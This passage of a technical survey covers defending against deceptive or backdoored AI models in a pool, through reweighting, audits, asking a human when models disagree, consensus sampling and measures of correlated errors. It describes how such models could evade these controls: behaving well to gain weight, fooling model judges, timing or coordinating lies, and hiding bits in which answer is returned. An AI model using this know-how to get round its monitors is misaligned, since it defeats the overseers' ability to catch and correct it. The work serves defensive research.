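An operator rarely knows the value of C, so Sima and colleagues estimate it from the lowest total reported loss of any model. Each time this total doubles, they reset all the weights and lower the learning rate. The true loss is then of order C log C log N. They also prove that lowering the rate gradually, without resets, can't match this. In their simulations with up to 4,096 experts, the loss grew roughly like C^1.03 with resets and C^1.44 with a standard gradual method. However, every reset also restores the influence of models that had lost it for lying, which is a drawback for an operator who fears deception.

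The analysis also extends to pools without a perfect model. If the best model's true loss is L* and the learning rate is tuned to C and L*, the regret is of order √(C(C + L*) log N) + C log N. With C = 10 and L* = 500, that is about 200, ignoring constant factors.

The timing of a false report also matters. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes an adversary that must choose its corruption before the learner acts from a stronger one that sees the action first. Under bandit feedback, the stronger adversary can save its whole corruption budget for the rounds in which the system follows a deceptive model.

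### When the judge is a model

Many operators would use another AI model to score the answers. A budget C describes such a judge poorly, because the judge's errors keep accumulating. If it is wrong about 10% of the answers, C is about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the bound of Papagiannis and colleagues exceeds the largest possible loss.

Random errors are much less harmful than that suggests. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, and the judge gives the opposite verdict with probability r, whichever model wrote the answer. On average, this shrinks every difference between models by a factor of 1 − 2r, so the ceiling on the true excess is 23/(1 − 2r). The ceiling is 29 if the judge is wrong 10% of the time and 57 if it is wrong 30% of the time, while at 50% the verdicts carry no information.

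A judge's errors do the most harm when they favour the deceptive models. Suppose the judge catches every honest mistake but misses 80% of deliberate lies because the deceptive models write convincing explanations. A deceptive model can then lie on 25% of decisions and still have the same measured error rate as an honest model that errs on 5%. The weights stay equal, the measured regret is zero, and ten such models add about 200 errors over the run.

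Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, find a similar asymmetry in a method that gives a set of possible answers, widening it after a reported miss and narrowing it after a reported hit. They mention noisy automatic evaluation of language models as one source of false reports. In their bound, false misses and false hits largely cancel if they are equally common, but an excess of either kind moves the method steadily away from its target.

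Random audits can correct for a biased judge. Let j be the judge's score for an answer, x the true loss, and ε the probability of an audit. The operator uses j as the loss in rounds without an audit and j + (x − j)/ε in rounds with one. This estimate averages to x, however biased the judge is. With ε = 0.05, a lie that the judge passed counts as a loss of 20 if audited and 0 otherwise. An honest answer that the judge wrongly failed counts as a loss of 1 without an audit and −19 with one, which averages to 0.

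A good judge still helps because the correction is zero whenever its score is right, which makes the estimates fluctuate less than with audits alone. But the correction works only on average over many decisions. If a model misleads the judge once, on the decision that matters most, there is a 95% chance that no audit will catch the error.

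## Asking a person when the models disagree

An audit comes after the decision, so it can't undo an irreversible act. The operator can instead check first, following the models only when they agree enough and otherwise asking a trusted person before acting. Even a sleeper with a perfect record can then fail if the honest models disagree with it.

The aim also changes. The operator has so far used the weights to limit total loss, but here tries to prevent every harmful act, including the first, while asking as few questions as possible.

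### A cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator, in a world that never resets. It starts with many models of how the demonstrator might behave, one of which must be exactly right, and weights them by Bayes' rule. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
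2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to the demonstrator choosing it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose, and updates the weights on the answer.

Suppose three kept models put the chance that a human reviewer would install an update at 90%, 80% and 70%. The learner installs it with probability 70%, rejects it with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%. If a fourth kept model puts that chance at 0%, the learner never installs the update without asking, and it asks with probability 90%.

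As long as the learner keeps the true model, it never does anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do. It is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any particular action, counting the rounds in which it asks. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the learner asks less often over time. With A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities over an endless run is at most A/α³ × (24/w + 12). For two actions, 100 equally weighted models and α = 0.001, this is about 4.8 trillion. In 10,000 rounds the sum can't exceed 10,000 even if the learner always asks, so the bound doesn't limit how often it asks in a run of that length.

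The learner did far better in a toy example, where it chose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. A client wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the time steps, so the learner asked a question in about 4% of those steps.

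Their last theorem bounds the probability, under the learner, of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The bound holds however bad the event is, whereas the regret bounds in earlier sections need a ceiling on losses. But it shrinks very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, and over 10,000 rounds it is useless even for one-in-a-billion events.

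If α is too large, the learner can drop the true model. In a pool of 100 equally weighted models, α = 0.02 would keep only 50, chosen arbitrarily, and would drop the true one half the time. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the learner, gives an example with ten billion equally weighted models, in which the learner keeps 10,000 that don't include the true one. The false models all behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator. The learner's later questions get no reply, so it concludes that the right behaviour was to do nothing. With α below one in ten billion, the learner would have kept the true model, detected the disagreement and asked the demonstrator at the critical moment.

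### A margin that liars cannot reach

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a simpler rule that needs far fewer questions. Every question has the answer 0 or 1, and each hypothesis about the person predicts a definite answer. The operator has to know an upper bound ε on the total starting weight of the deceptive hypotheses and a lower bound δ on the starting weight of the true one. The operator starts by discarding every hypothesis whose weight is below δ.

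Let p₀ be the starting weight of the surviving hypotheses that answer 0, and p₁ the same for 1. In each round:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if nobody answers 1, the system answers 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if nobody answers 0, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it asks the person, and discards every hypothesis that gave the other answer.

If one answer leads by more than ε, it would still lead if every deceptive hypothesis were removed. Kosoy assumes that a prediction made without deceptive hypotheses is safe. The person's answers never contradict the true hypothesis, so it is always among the surviving hypotheses, and when they all agree, they give the same answer as the true one.

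The number of questions follows from how much weight each answer removes. Let W be the surviving weight. The system asks only if the two sides are within ε of each other, so the lighter side weighs at least (W − ε)/2. Even if the person agrees with the heavier side, the weight left over is

new W ≤ (W + ε)/2, or equivalently new W − ε ≤ (W − ε)/2

The part of the weight above ε therefore at least halves with every question. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, the surviving weight is of the same order as ε. From then on, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, and there is room for only about ε/δ of those. The total is roughly

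log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 3.3 + 10, or about 13 questions. The formula is approximate and can be slightly low. For 100 equally weighted hypotheses, an exact count of the worst case gives 16. This maximum doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the person would answer at most 16 questions in 10,000 rounds or in a million.

A sleeper gains nothing under this rule by being accurate. The margin is a fixed amount of starting weight, so hypotheses that began with 10% can never produce a lead of more than 10% by themselves, however many others the system has discarded. Under Hedge with η = 0.1, by contrast, ten sleepers raised their share from 10% to 94% by behaving well for 5,000 rounds.

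### When deceptive hypotheses outweigh the true one

The rule can require many questions when ε is large. In Christiano's hard case, nearly every decision draws a false objection from a different deceptive hypothesis. With N equally weighted hypotheses, only one of which is true, δ is 1/N and ε is nearly 1, so Kosoy's formula gives about N questions, as does Christiano's argument. With a million hypotheses, the Halving Algorithm would make at most 19 mistakes, but one of them could be catastrophic.

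If ten out of 100 hypotheses are deceptive and each falsely objects to a different decision, the system asks no questions, because every false objection loses by 99 to 1, well beyond the margin of 10.

Christiano accepts Kosoy's count of the questions needed when people behave deterministically. If people behave partly at random, a deceptive hypothesis can avoid detection by shifting probabilities only slightly, and Christiano expects the number of questions to grow like (ε/δ)². If ε/δ is ten, that is on the order of 100 questions.

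The main dispute is about how large ε/δ would be for a system that searches a vast space of programs. Such a search usually favours simple programs by halving a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that the ratio is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If a full description of the person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised to find the intended program 100 bits longer than an effective deceptive one. That difference alone would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰.

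Cohen's best guess is that the intended program is shorter than a deceptive one. A deceptive program has to work out the right answer and also decide when to lie, so the part that works out the right answer should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replies that a part can be longer than the whole program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A clever deceptive program might compress its description of the person in this way.

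Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, agrees that nobody knows how to prove that a deceptive hypothesis must be more complex than an honest one. Kosoy at first argued that the ratio shouldn't be large unless we live in a simulation run by deceivers, but later withdrew part of that argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* also moves from scepticism to partial agreement with Christiano. Nobody in this debate has measured the ratio for a real system, and the disagreement looks unlikely to end without new theory.

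Cohen and Christiano also disagree about whether deceptive hypotheses would spread out their lies, as the hard case requires. Spreading them out would help all the deceivers by exhausting the person's patience. Cohen argues that each one would still prefer the best moment for itself, so many would lie at once and a single question would eliminate them all. Christiano answers that the system would probably ask at such a moment, so a competent deceiver would wait until fewer others were lying and it might succeed. Christiano's argument seems stronger, since even a deceiver that cared only about its own success would avoid a moment when it expected to fail.

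### Finished models instead of hypotheses

An operator with a pool of 100 finished models has an easier problem in one respect, because the honest share may be 0.9. Companies tried to build honest models, whereas a search through all short programs might produce mostly deceivers. Nothing like the ratio 2¹⁰⁰ arises in a pool of 100.

But Kosoy's rule depends on a true hypothesis that always survives, and no model in this pool is always right. Even the honest models err on 5% of decisions. Each hard question could eliminate nearly half of the remaining honest models, until only the ten deceptive ones are left. They would then be unanimous, and the system would follow them without asking a person.

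The operator can keep the margin but stop eliminating models. Every model then keeps its starting weight, and the system acts only if one answer leads by more than 10 votes out of 100. The next table shows the effect, assuming that honest models err independently and the ten deceptive models always vote for the wrong answer.

| Chance that an honest model is right | Plain vote wrong | System asks | System acts wrongly without asking |
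|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | practically never | practically never | practically never |
| 70% | 0.2% | 4% | practically never |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 2% |
| 55% | 54% | 75% | 14% |

The system acts on a wrong answer only if at least 46 of the 90 honest models support it, so the deceptive models can't overturn an honest majority. They can make the system ask a person only if at least 35 honest models are wrong.

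Without eliminations, however, the number of questions has no fixed limit. The person answers about 60 questions if 1% of 10,000 decisions are as hard as those in the third row, and 6,000 if all of them are. The operator could still use Hedge to pick out the more accurate models, but would then have to limit each model's weight so that the combined weight of the deceptive models never exceeds the margin.

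Honest models that share a blind spot are still a problem. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worries that networks trained in similar ways would make the same unusual errors, and Cohen agrees that the theorem does not protect against this. The person may then never learn of a back door that most of the honest models overlook, as can also happen with audits that target disagreement.

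### How quickly the person can step back

Both of those rules compare rival predictions of what the person would do. Plaut and colleagues use a method that also asks for help when a case looks unfamiliar, and they measure success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They first prove that, in the worst case, any method whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if the person, whom they call the mentor, never would.

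The proof divides all possible cases into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the other sections. Suppose there are 100 sections, and a wrong action carries a 0.25% chance of catastrophe on average. An agent that asks about ten sections must guess in the other 90. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it makes about 4,500 wrong decisions in 10,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. It can't correct its guesses because it never observes the risks it takes.

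We can avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor follows some rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Roughly, a learner who sees the mentor's earlier answers must be able to predict later ones with few mistakes, even if an adversary picks the cases. The construction above violates this condition because the right action can change arbitrarily from one section to the next.

Under that assumption, Plaut and colleagues combine two methods:

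- A version of Hedge gives a weight to each possible rule for the mentor's behaviour and updates the weights after random questions to the mentor. This limits how often the agent chooses a different action from the mentor's.
- The agent also asks whenever a case is too far from every earlier case in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose the action it now proposes. This limits how dangerous any single mistake can be.

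The second part requires that if the agent reuses an action the mentor chose in a similar case, the added risk compared with the right action is at most proportional to the distance between the two cases. Then, as the planned run gets longer, both the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that seek rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe, in a world where some actions permanently close off others. In the paper's simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that can't ask for help can only tell them apart by trying one. If it took the bad action, many earlier guarantees would measure only how well it did afterwards, when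 all its options were equally poor. The 2025 guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who began in the same place and took the good action.

The proof turns an ordinary learning method into a safe and useful one in three stages. The first shows that the method still works if it learns only from random questions. The second adds questions about unfamiliar cases, which makes the method avoid catastrophe. The third leaves the method unchanged and splits the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts, the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. If the method is guaranteed to avoid every kind of catastrophe, both losses are small, because a low enough risk of irreversible damage keeps the agent in situations about as good as the mentor's.

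The bounds on the number of questions and on the shortfall in reward both grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. For 10,000 rounds, leaving out other factors, this power of T is 1,000 for one dimension, about 6,600 for ten and about 9,600 for 100. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the fraction of rounds in which the reviewer is asked requires a run about four million times as long. A software update has far more than ten relevant features, so an operator can't expect this theorem to save the reviewer much work. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

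Their agent also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. An attacker who controls the updates could design a harmful update to resemble ones the reviewer has already approved, and the guarantee holds only if the detector still flags it as unfamiliar.

### Whether asking is safe

Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking a person never turns safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, an assumption Kosoy says deserves to be questioned. If the pool reviews software updates, waiting usually does little harm. If it controls a car on a motorway or defends a network under attack, doing nothing for a minute may be dangerous. The operator then needs a fallback that is safe to take without an answer, such as braking gently or disconnecting the network.

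Christiano raises this concern on a larger scale, where all the well-behaved systems might stop to ask at the same time. If many companies defended their networks with such pools, a new kind of attack could make every pool ask at once, while the attackers' own systems would carry on without asking. Kosoy would begin with a single AI project that works out how to organise the others, which postpones the problem until that project succeeds.

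Deceptive models can also waste the person's time, because under the rule of Cohen and colleagues a single kept model is enough to cause questions. If one deceptive model in a pool of 100 equally weighted models gives every right action a probability of 50% while the rest are certain, the system asks in half of all rounds. Each answer halves the deceptive model's weight relative to the others. With α = 0.001, the system drops it after four answers, so ten such models taking turns cause about 40 questions. With the α of 10⁻¹⁴ from the restaurant example, each one lasts for 40 answers and the ten cause about 400 questions. A smaller α makes the system less likely to drop the true model, but it also lets deceptive models cause more questions.

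The person also has to answer correctly. Under Kosoy's rule, a wrong answer permanently discards the true hypothesis. If the person errs on 1% of questions, the chance of at least one error in 16 questions is 15%. A 1% error rate may be optimistic, because the questions that divide the models are likely to be hard for people too. With fixed weights and no eliminations, an error affects only the decision at hand, though that decision may be irreversible.

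The strongest theorems of Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't depend on how often the learner asks. Real reviewers may break this assumption. A reviewer asked 16 times in 10,000 rounds may be out of practice, and one asked 6,000 times may start approving without looking.

Asking a person also doesn't help if the harm doesn't come from the model's answer. A malicious model might attack through the physical side effects of running on a computer, before anyone compares its answer with the others. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* says the best defence they know of is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. It is usually far slower than ordinary computation.

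Most of these results guarantee only that the agent does about as well as its human mentor. Plaut and colleagues note one exception, an earlier theorem by Kosoy for worlds with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses. It shows that an agent can eventually outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who almost never causes a catastrophe, and suggest that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

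## Answering only where several models agree

Picking a model at random can mean following a deceptive one on the very first prompt, before any model has a record, and a vote doesn't help if every honest model writes a different program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that compares probabilities instead of finished answers. A language model picks each token at random, using probabilities that it computes, so the operator can calculate how likely each of the other models was to write exactly the same program. The algorithm will probably reject a program that only one model was at all likely to write, even if nobody can find a fault in it.

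The idea comes from copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) trains two models on separate halves of a dataset, then combines them so that each output's probability is proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. The combined model almost never reproduces a work that appeared in only one half.

### The algorithm

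The operator chooses s, the number of models it is prepared to assume are safe (without knowing which), and R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt it then follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the N models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the N models gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all N. Return the answer with a probability equal to that ratio.
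4. Otherwise try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and s = 2. A and B are honest, and C usually writes one particular program with a back door.

| Answer | A | B | C | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it | Chance that one attempt returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 75% | 0.015 |
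| Program with a back door | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0005% | 0.000001 |

One attempt here has a one-in-a-million chance of returning the back door, compared with 20% for a random pick. The last column always equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, because the chance of drawing an answer is the average of all N probabilities, and step 3 divides by that same average.

The calculation requires true probabilities. If C's supplier reported one in a million instead of 0.6, all three figures would match and the algorithm would accept the back door every time C wrote it. The operator therefore has to run the models itself or be able to check the figures.

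### Why the risk stays low

Write g(y) for the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to answer y, so one attempt returns y with probability g(y). Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and take the s models least likely to produce something in U. Their average probability for y can't be below g(y), which averages the s smallest. Adding this up over all the answers in U shows that one attempt returns an unsafe answer with at most the average risk of those s models. There are at most R attempts, so

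risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

The bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an unsafe answer. It also doesn't depend on the models' track records, so a sleeper gains nothing from years of good behaviour.

If honest models write a back door once in a million times and R = 10, the risk of a back door is at most 1 in 100,000. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) explains that the bound is of little use if users can trick today's models into harmful answers perhaps 5% of the time, because a factor of ten then allows 50%. The method suits harms that an honest model would almost never cause by accident.

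Kalai and colleagues also show that the algorithm behaves exactly as if s safe models had supplied R answers and the other models could only influence which one it returned, if any. This choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information. With R = 4, that is 2.3 bits per prompt, which could add up to nearly three kilobytes over 10,000 prompts. The copyright version has a similar weakness. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that that version's guarantee covers only a single prompt.

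### How often it abstains

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers. This is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and it measures how much the models' probabilities overlap. The chance that all R attempts fail is

(1 − Z)^R

If the models are identical, Z is 1 and the algorithm always answers. If every possible answer has at least s models that would never give it, Z is 0 and the algorithm always abstains.

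Deceptive models can lower Z by giving zero probability to everything an honest model would write. Suppose the 90 honest models in the running example are identical and the ten deceptive ones do this. With s = 90, the 90 smallest probabilities for each honest answer are ten zeros and 80 equal values from honest models, so Z is 80/90, or about 0.89, and the algorithm nearly always answers within a few attempts. With s = 10, the ten smallest are all zeros, so Z is 0 and the deceptive models block every answer. Lowering s therefore makes the algorithm safer but easier to block.

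Honest models are rarely identical, so their outputs may overlap only partly. Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half of the models are safe, Z, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is at least the safe models' shared probability divided by s. With three models, two of them safe (s = 2) and sharing 20% of their probability, Z is at least 0.1. The chance that ten attempts all fail is then at most 35%.

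They also prove that no method can achieve a better trade-off between risk and abstention. Suppose some method answers with probability a, and its risk is never more than M times the average risk of the safest s models, whatever the unsafe set. Applied to a single answer y, this means that the method returns y with probability at most M × g(y). Adding up over all answers gives a ≤ M × Z, so

M ≥ a/Z

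Consensus sampling achieves exactly a/Z. A method that never abstains has a = 1, so its factor M must be at least 1/Z.

### Tests on images and text

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that source produced. Picking a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no images with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

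The two ordinary sources had identical probabilities, so this was an easy case. The formula gives Z = 0.5 and abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which match the results as closely as can be expected with only 30 prompts. The test confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether different models overlap enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which two small models trained on separate data typically shared about 80–85% of their probability for the next token. Multiplying that overlap over 100 tokens gives less than one in a million. The true overlap of whole texts can be larger, because one model may give a text's first word more probability than the other does and its second word less, and such differences partly cancel. But if Z were one in a million, the operator would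 need about a million attempts to get an answer most of the time, and the risk bound would be worthless.

Models' answers overlap more when they are short, and most when they are yes or no. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having each large model give only a short hint to the same small model, which then writes the answer.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on fine-tuned language models in *Defense via Consensus*. In one test, they trained each of two models to start every answer with its own code word. No answer was likely under both models, and the algorithm abstained on all 64 requests.

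In another test, four models were trained from the same base model, one on bad medical advice and three on sound advice. The algorithm answered only 2 of 80 medical requests with s = 1 but 78 with s = 3, and one of those 78 answers was bad. Picking a model at random would have given about 12 bad answers. The guarantee alone would have allowed far more bad answers, since the three safer models gave bad advice about 4% of the time and the algorithm had up to 20 attempts. Those three models also shared training data, which probably made their answers overlap more.

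Narang and colleagues also tested rules that check for agreement at each token instead of over the whole answer. The simplest takes the smallest probability that any model gives to each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. In the code-word test, it dropped both code words and kept the two models' shared habit of ending with a joke in 305 of 320 answers. In the four-model test, it answered all 80 medical requests, but eight answers were bad. Each rescaling can increase the risk, and the increases multiply as the text gets longer.

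### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. The method makes the same R attempts but stores the rejected answers. If every attempt fails, it shortlists the min(s, R) answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then scores each shortlisted answer by adding up the N − s largest probabilities that the models gave that answer, and returns the one with the highest score.

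The paper states that the risk is at most N times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. The extra amount is (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The proof calls this negligible because Z is above zero and R grows with a security parameter. But the factor of N holds only if R is at most N, so R can keep growing only if the operator keeps adding models. For a pool of 100, the most favourable case is R = 100:

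| Z | Chance that all 100 attempts fail | Smallest possible M if the method always answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically zero | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 1,000,000 |

The extra amount is negligible only if the models overlap well, in which case ordinary consensus sampling rarely abstains anyway. If Z is well below 1/N, the claimed bound contradicts the earlier proof that a method that always answers needs a factor of at least 1/Z.

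The paper's simulations show that the term can be large. Ordinary consensus sampling, which abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, abstained in 72% to 83% of runs, depending on the setting. The new method must therefore have reached its final choice about as often.

That final choice can favour deceptive models. In the three-model example, the highest probability any one model assigns is 0.6 for the back door and 0.03 for the ordinary program, so the back door is chosen if both are shortlisted. In the running example, suppose the honest models' programs don't overlap and the ten deceptive models each always write a harmful one. With R = 10 and s = 51, the value of s that the paper uses for a pool of this size, every rejected answer is shortlisted. The method then returns a harmful program whenever it has drawn at least one, which happens 65% of the time. A random pick would return a harmful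 program 10% of the time, and ordinary consensus sampling would abstain.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a large gain in "safe rate", which averages 77% for the new method and 13% for ordinary consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of runs that return an answer from a safe model, so abstentions count as failures. But the new method also returned more answers from unsafe models. When unsafe models were a minority and didn't collude, it returned their answers in 17% of runs, compared with about 8% for ordinary consensus sampling. When they colluded, the figures were 32% and about 16%. These figures don't measure harm directly, because an unsafe model can also write a harmless answer.

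The paper adds a feedback step. If an answer later turns out to be unsafe, the algorithm finds the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. Like the Halving Algorithm, however, it can drop an honest model after one mistake. It also acts only after the first harmful answer has been given.

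### Guarding the first prompt and learning from the rest

Consensus sampling does not adjust a model's influence based on its past outputs, so a model that has tried to plant 50 back doors has as much influence on the next prompt as it had on the first. Multiplicative weights would reduce that influence, but only after feedback on the model's deceptive outputs.

Consensus sampling gives the stronger guarantee against rare harms such as back doors, while Hedge gives the stronger one against ordinary mistakes. If honest models write a back door once in a million times and R = 4, consensus sampling has at most a 4% chance of returning one over 10,000 prompts. Hedge, which picks a model at random according to the multiplicative weights, has a 10% chance of following a lie the first time all ten deceptive models defect together. If honest models make ordinary mistakes on 5% of decisions, consensus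 sampling with R = 4 limits the chance of a mistake only to 20% per decision, while the regret bound limits Hedge's average error rate to about 5.2%.

No published method appears to combine the two with a proof that covers both. The feedback step above comes without a proof that removing models lowers the risk. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses feedback to learn when to abstain, but only for a single language model.

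Part of combining this method with reweighting is straightforward. The operator could draw models in proportion to their weights. Instead of averaging the s smallest probabilities, it could average the smallest ones whose models together hold a fixed share of the weight, such as 80%. The proof for a single prompt still works as long as honest models hold at least that share. Under plain Hedge, sleepers could break this condition by behaving well, but a cap of 2% on each model's weight would prevent that.

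The regret bound is harder to keep because it assumes that the system follows models in proportion to their weights, whereas consensus sampling rejects some answers more often than others. The bound also doesn't define a loss for when the system abstains. A person could answer those prompts instead, but would have to do most of the work if the models rarely overlap.

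## Evidence from pools of language models

Nearly all the guarantees so far improve as honest models hold more of the starting weight. The running example assumes they hold 90%, but nobody has measured this share for a real pool. An operator also can't use the theory to predict how often honest models will make the same mistake, which largely determines how well a vote works.

### Whether deceptive models would be a minority

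AI companies use many of the same methods to make their models behave well, so one flaw in those methods could affect most of a pool. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods with seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weak points, though some overlap less than others. They also show that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one of ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one of ten cases if they always failed together.

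Their analysis is theoretical and concerns several safeguards on one system. But if companies rely on the same safeguards, a condition that defeats one safeguard could produce deceptive models at many companies at once.

A simple calculation shows when a mixed pool is safer than a uniform one. Suppose the training that all the models share produces deceptive models with probability 30%. In a uniform pool, either every model is deceptive or none is. Now suppose that differences in training flip each model's status independently with probability 0.2. A large pool is then about 80% deceptive with probability 30%, and about 20% deceptive otherwise. If the chance of a catastrophe is the deceptive fraction raised to a power k, the overall danger is

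0.3 × 0.8^k + 0.7 × 0.2^k

In the uniform pool, the danger is 0.30 for every k. With the flips, it falls to about 0.16 if k = 3 but rises to about 0.58 if k = 0.5. Even at k = 3, more variety helps only until the probability of a flip reaches about 0.4, where the danger is lowest, at about 0.11.

An honest minority can prevent most of the harm if k is large. An honest model might demonstrate a back door that another model planted, reveal the signals that deceptive models use to coordinate, or show a dangerous ability that the others hide in tests. When k is small, a few deceptive models are almost as dangerous as a whole pool of them, because a single model might be enough to leak secrets, copy itself to outside computers or corrupt the training data of later models. Honest warnings help only if somebody checks them in time, so k is probably lower for pools that act quickly and without review.

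The effect of the flips also depends on how the operator combines the answers. If all the deceptive models defect in the same round, an operator who picks a model at random follows a deceptive one with probability equal to their fraction, so k = 1 and the flips raise the danger from 0.30 to 0.38. If the operator takes a vote instead and the honest models agree, the danger jumps from zero to one when the deceptive fraction passes a half, so the flips leave the danger at 0.30.

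However, reweighting can help when the models differ, though not if all of them are deceptive. Over 10,000 rounds, the excess over the average honest model is at most about 90 if 20% of the models are honest, and about 23 if 90% are.

### Mistakes that models share

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but none appears to have measured whether models from different companies turn deceptive together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

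Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although no public information links the two. An operator who assigned starting weights by supplier would have treated these two models as independent.

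Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a similarity score that is zero if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks they used, more accurate models were more alike.

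The same problem appears in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were marked wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%). Correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so they can understate how often a whole pool fails at once. Seventeen questions is a small sample, and a faulty answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. But if every model really is wrong on a question, no weighting of their answers can select a right one.

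Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of N models is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between two models' errors. When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, r was 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, the votes of the 90 honest models in the running example would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent votes.

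Kohli's panel was right on 72% of questions, about the same as its best member. It would have reached about 94% if the models had erred independently. Established methods, including weighting votes by accuracy, closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers. On three other tasks, the panel was also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

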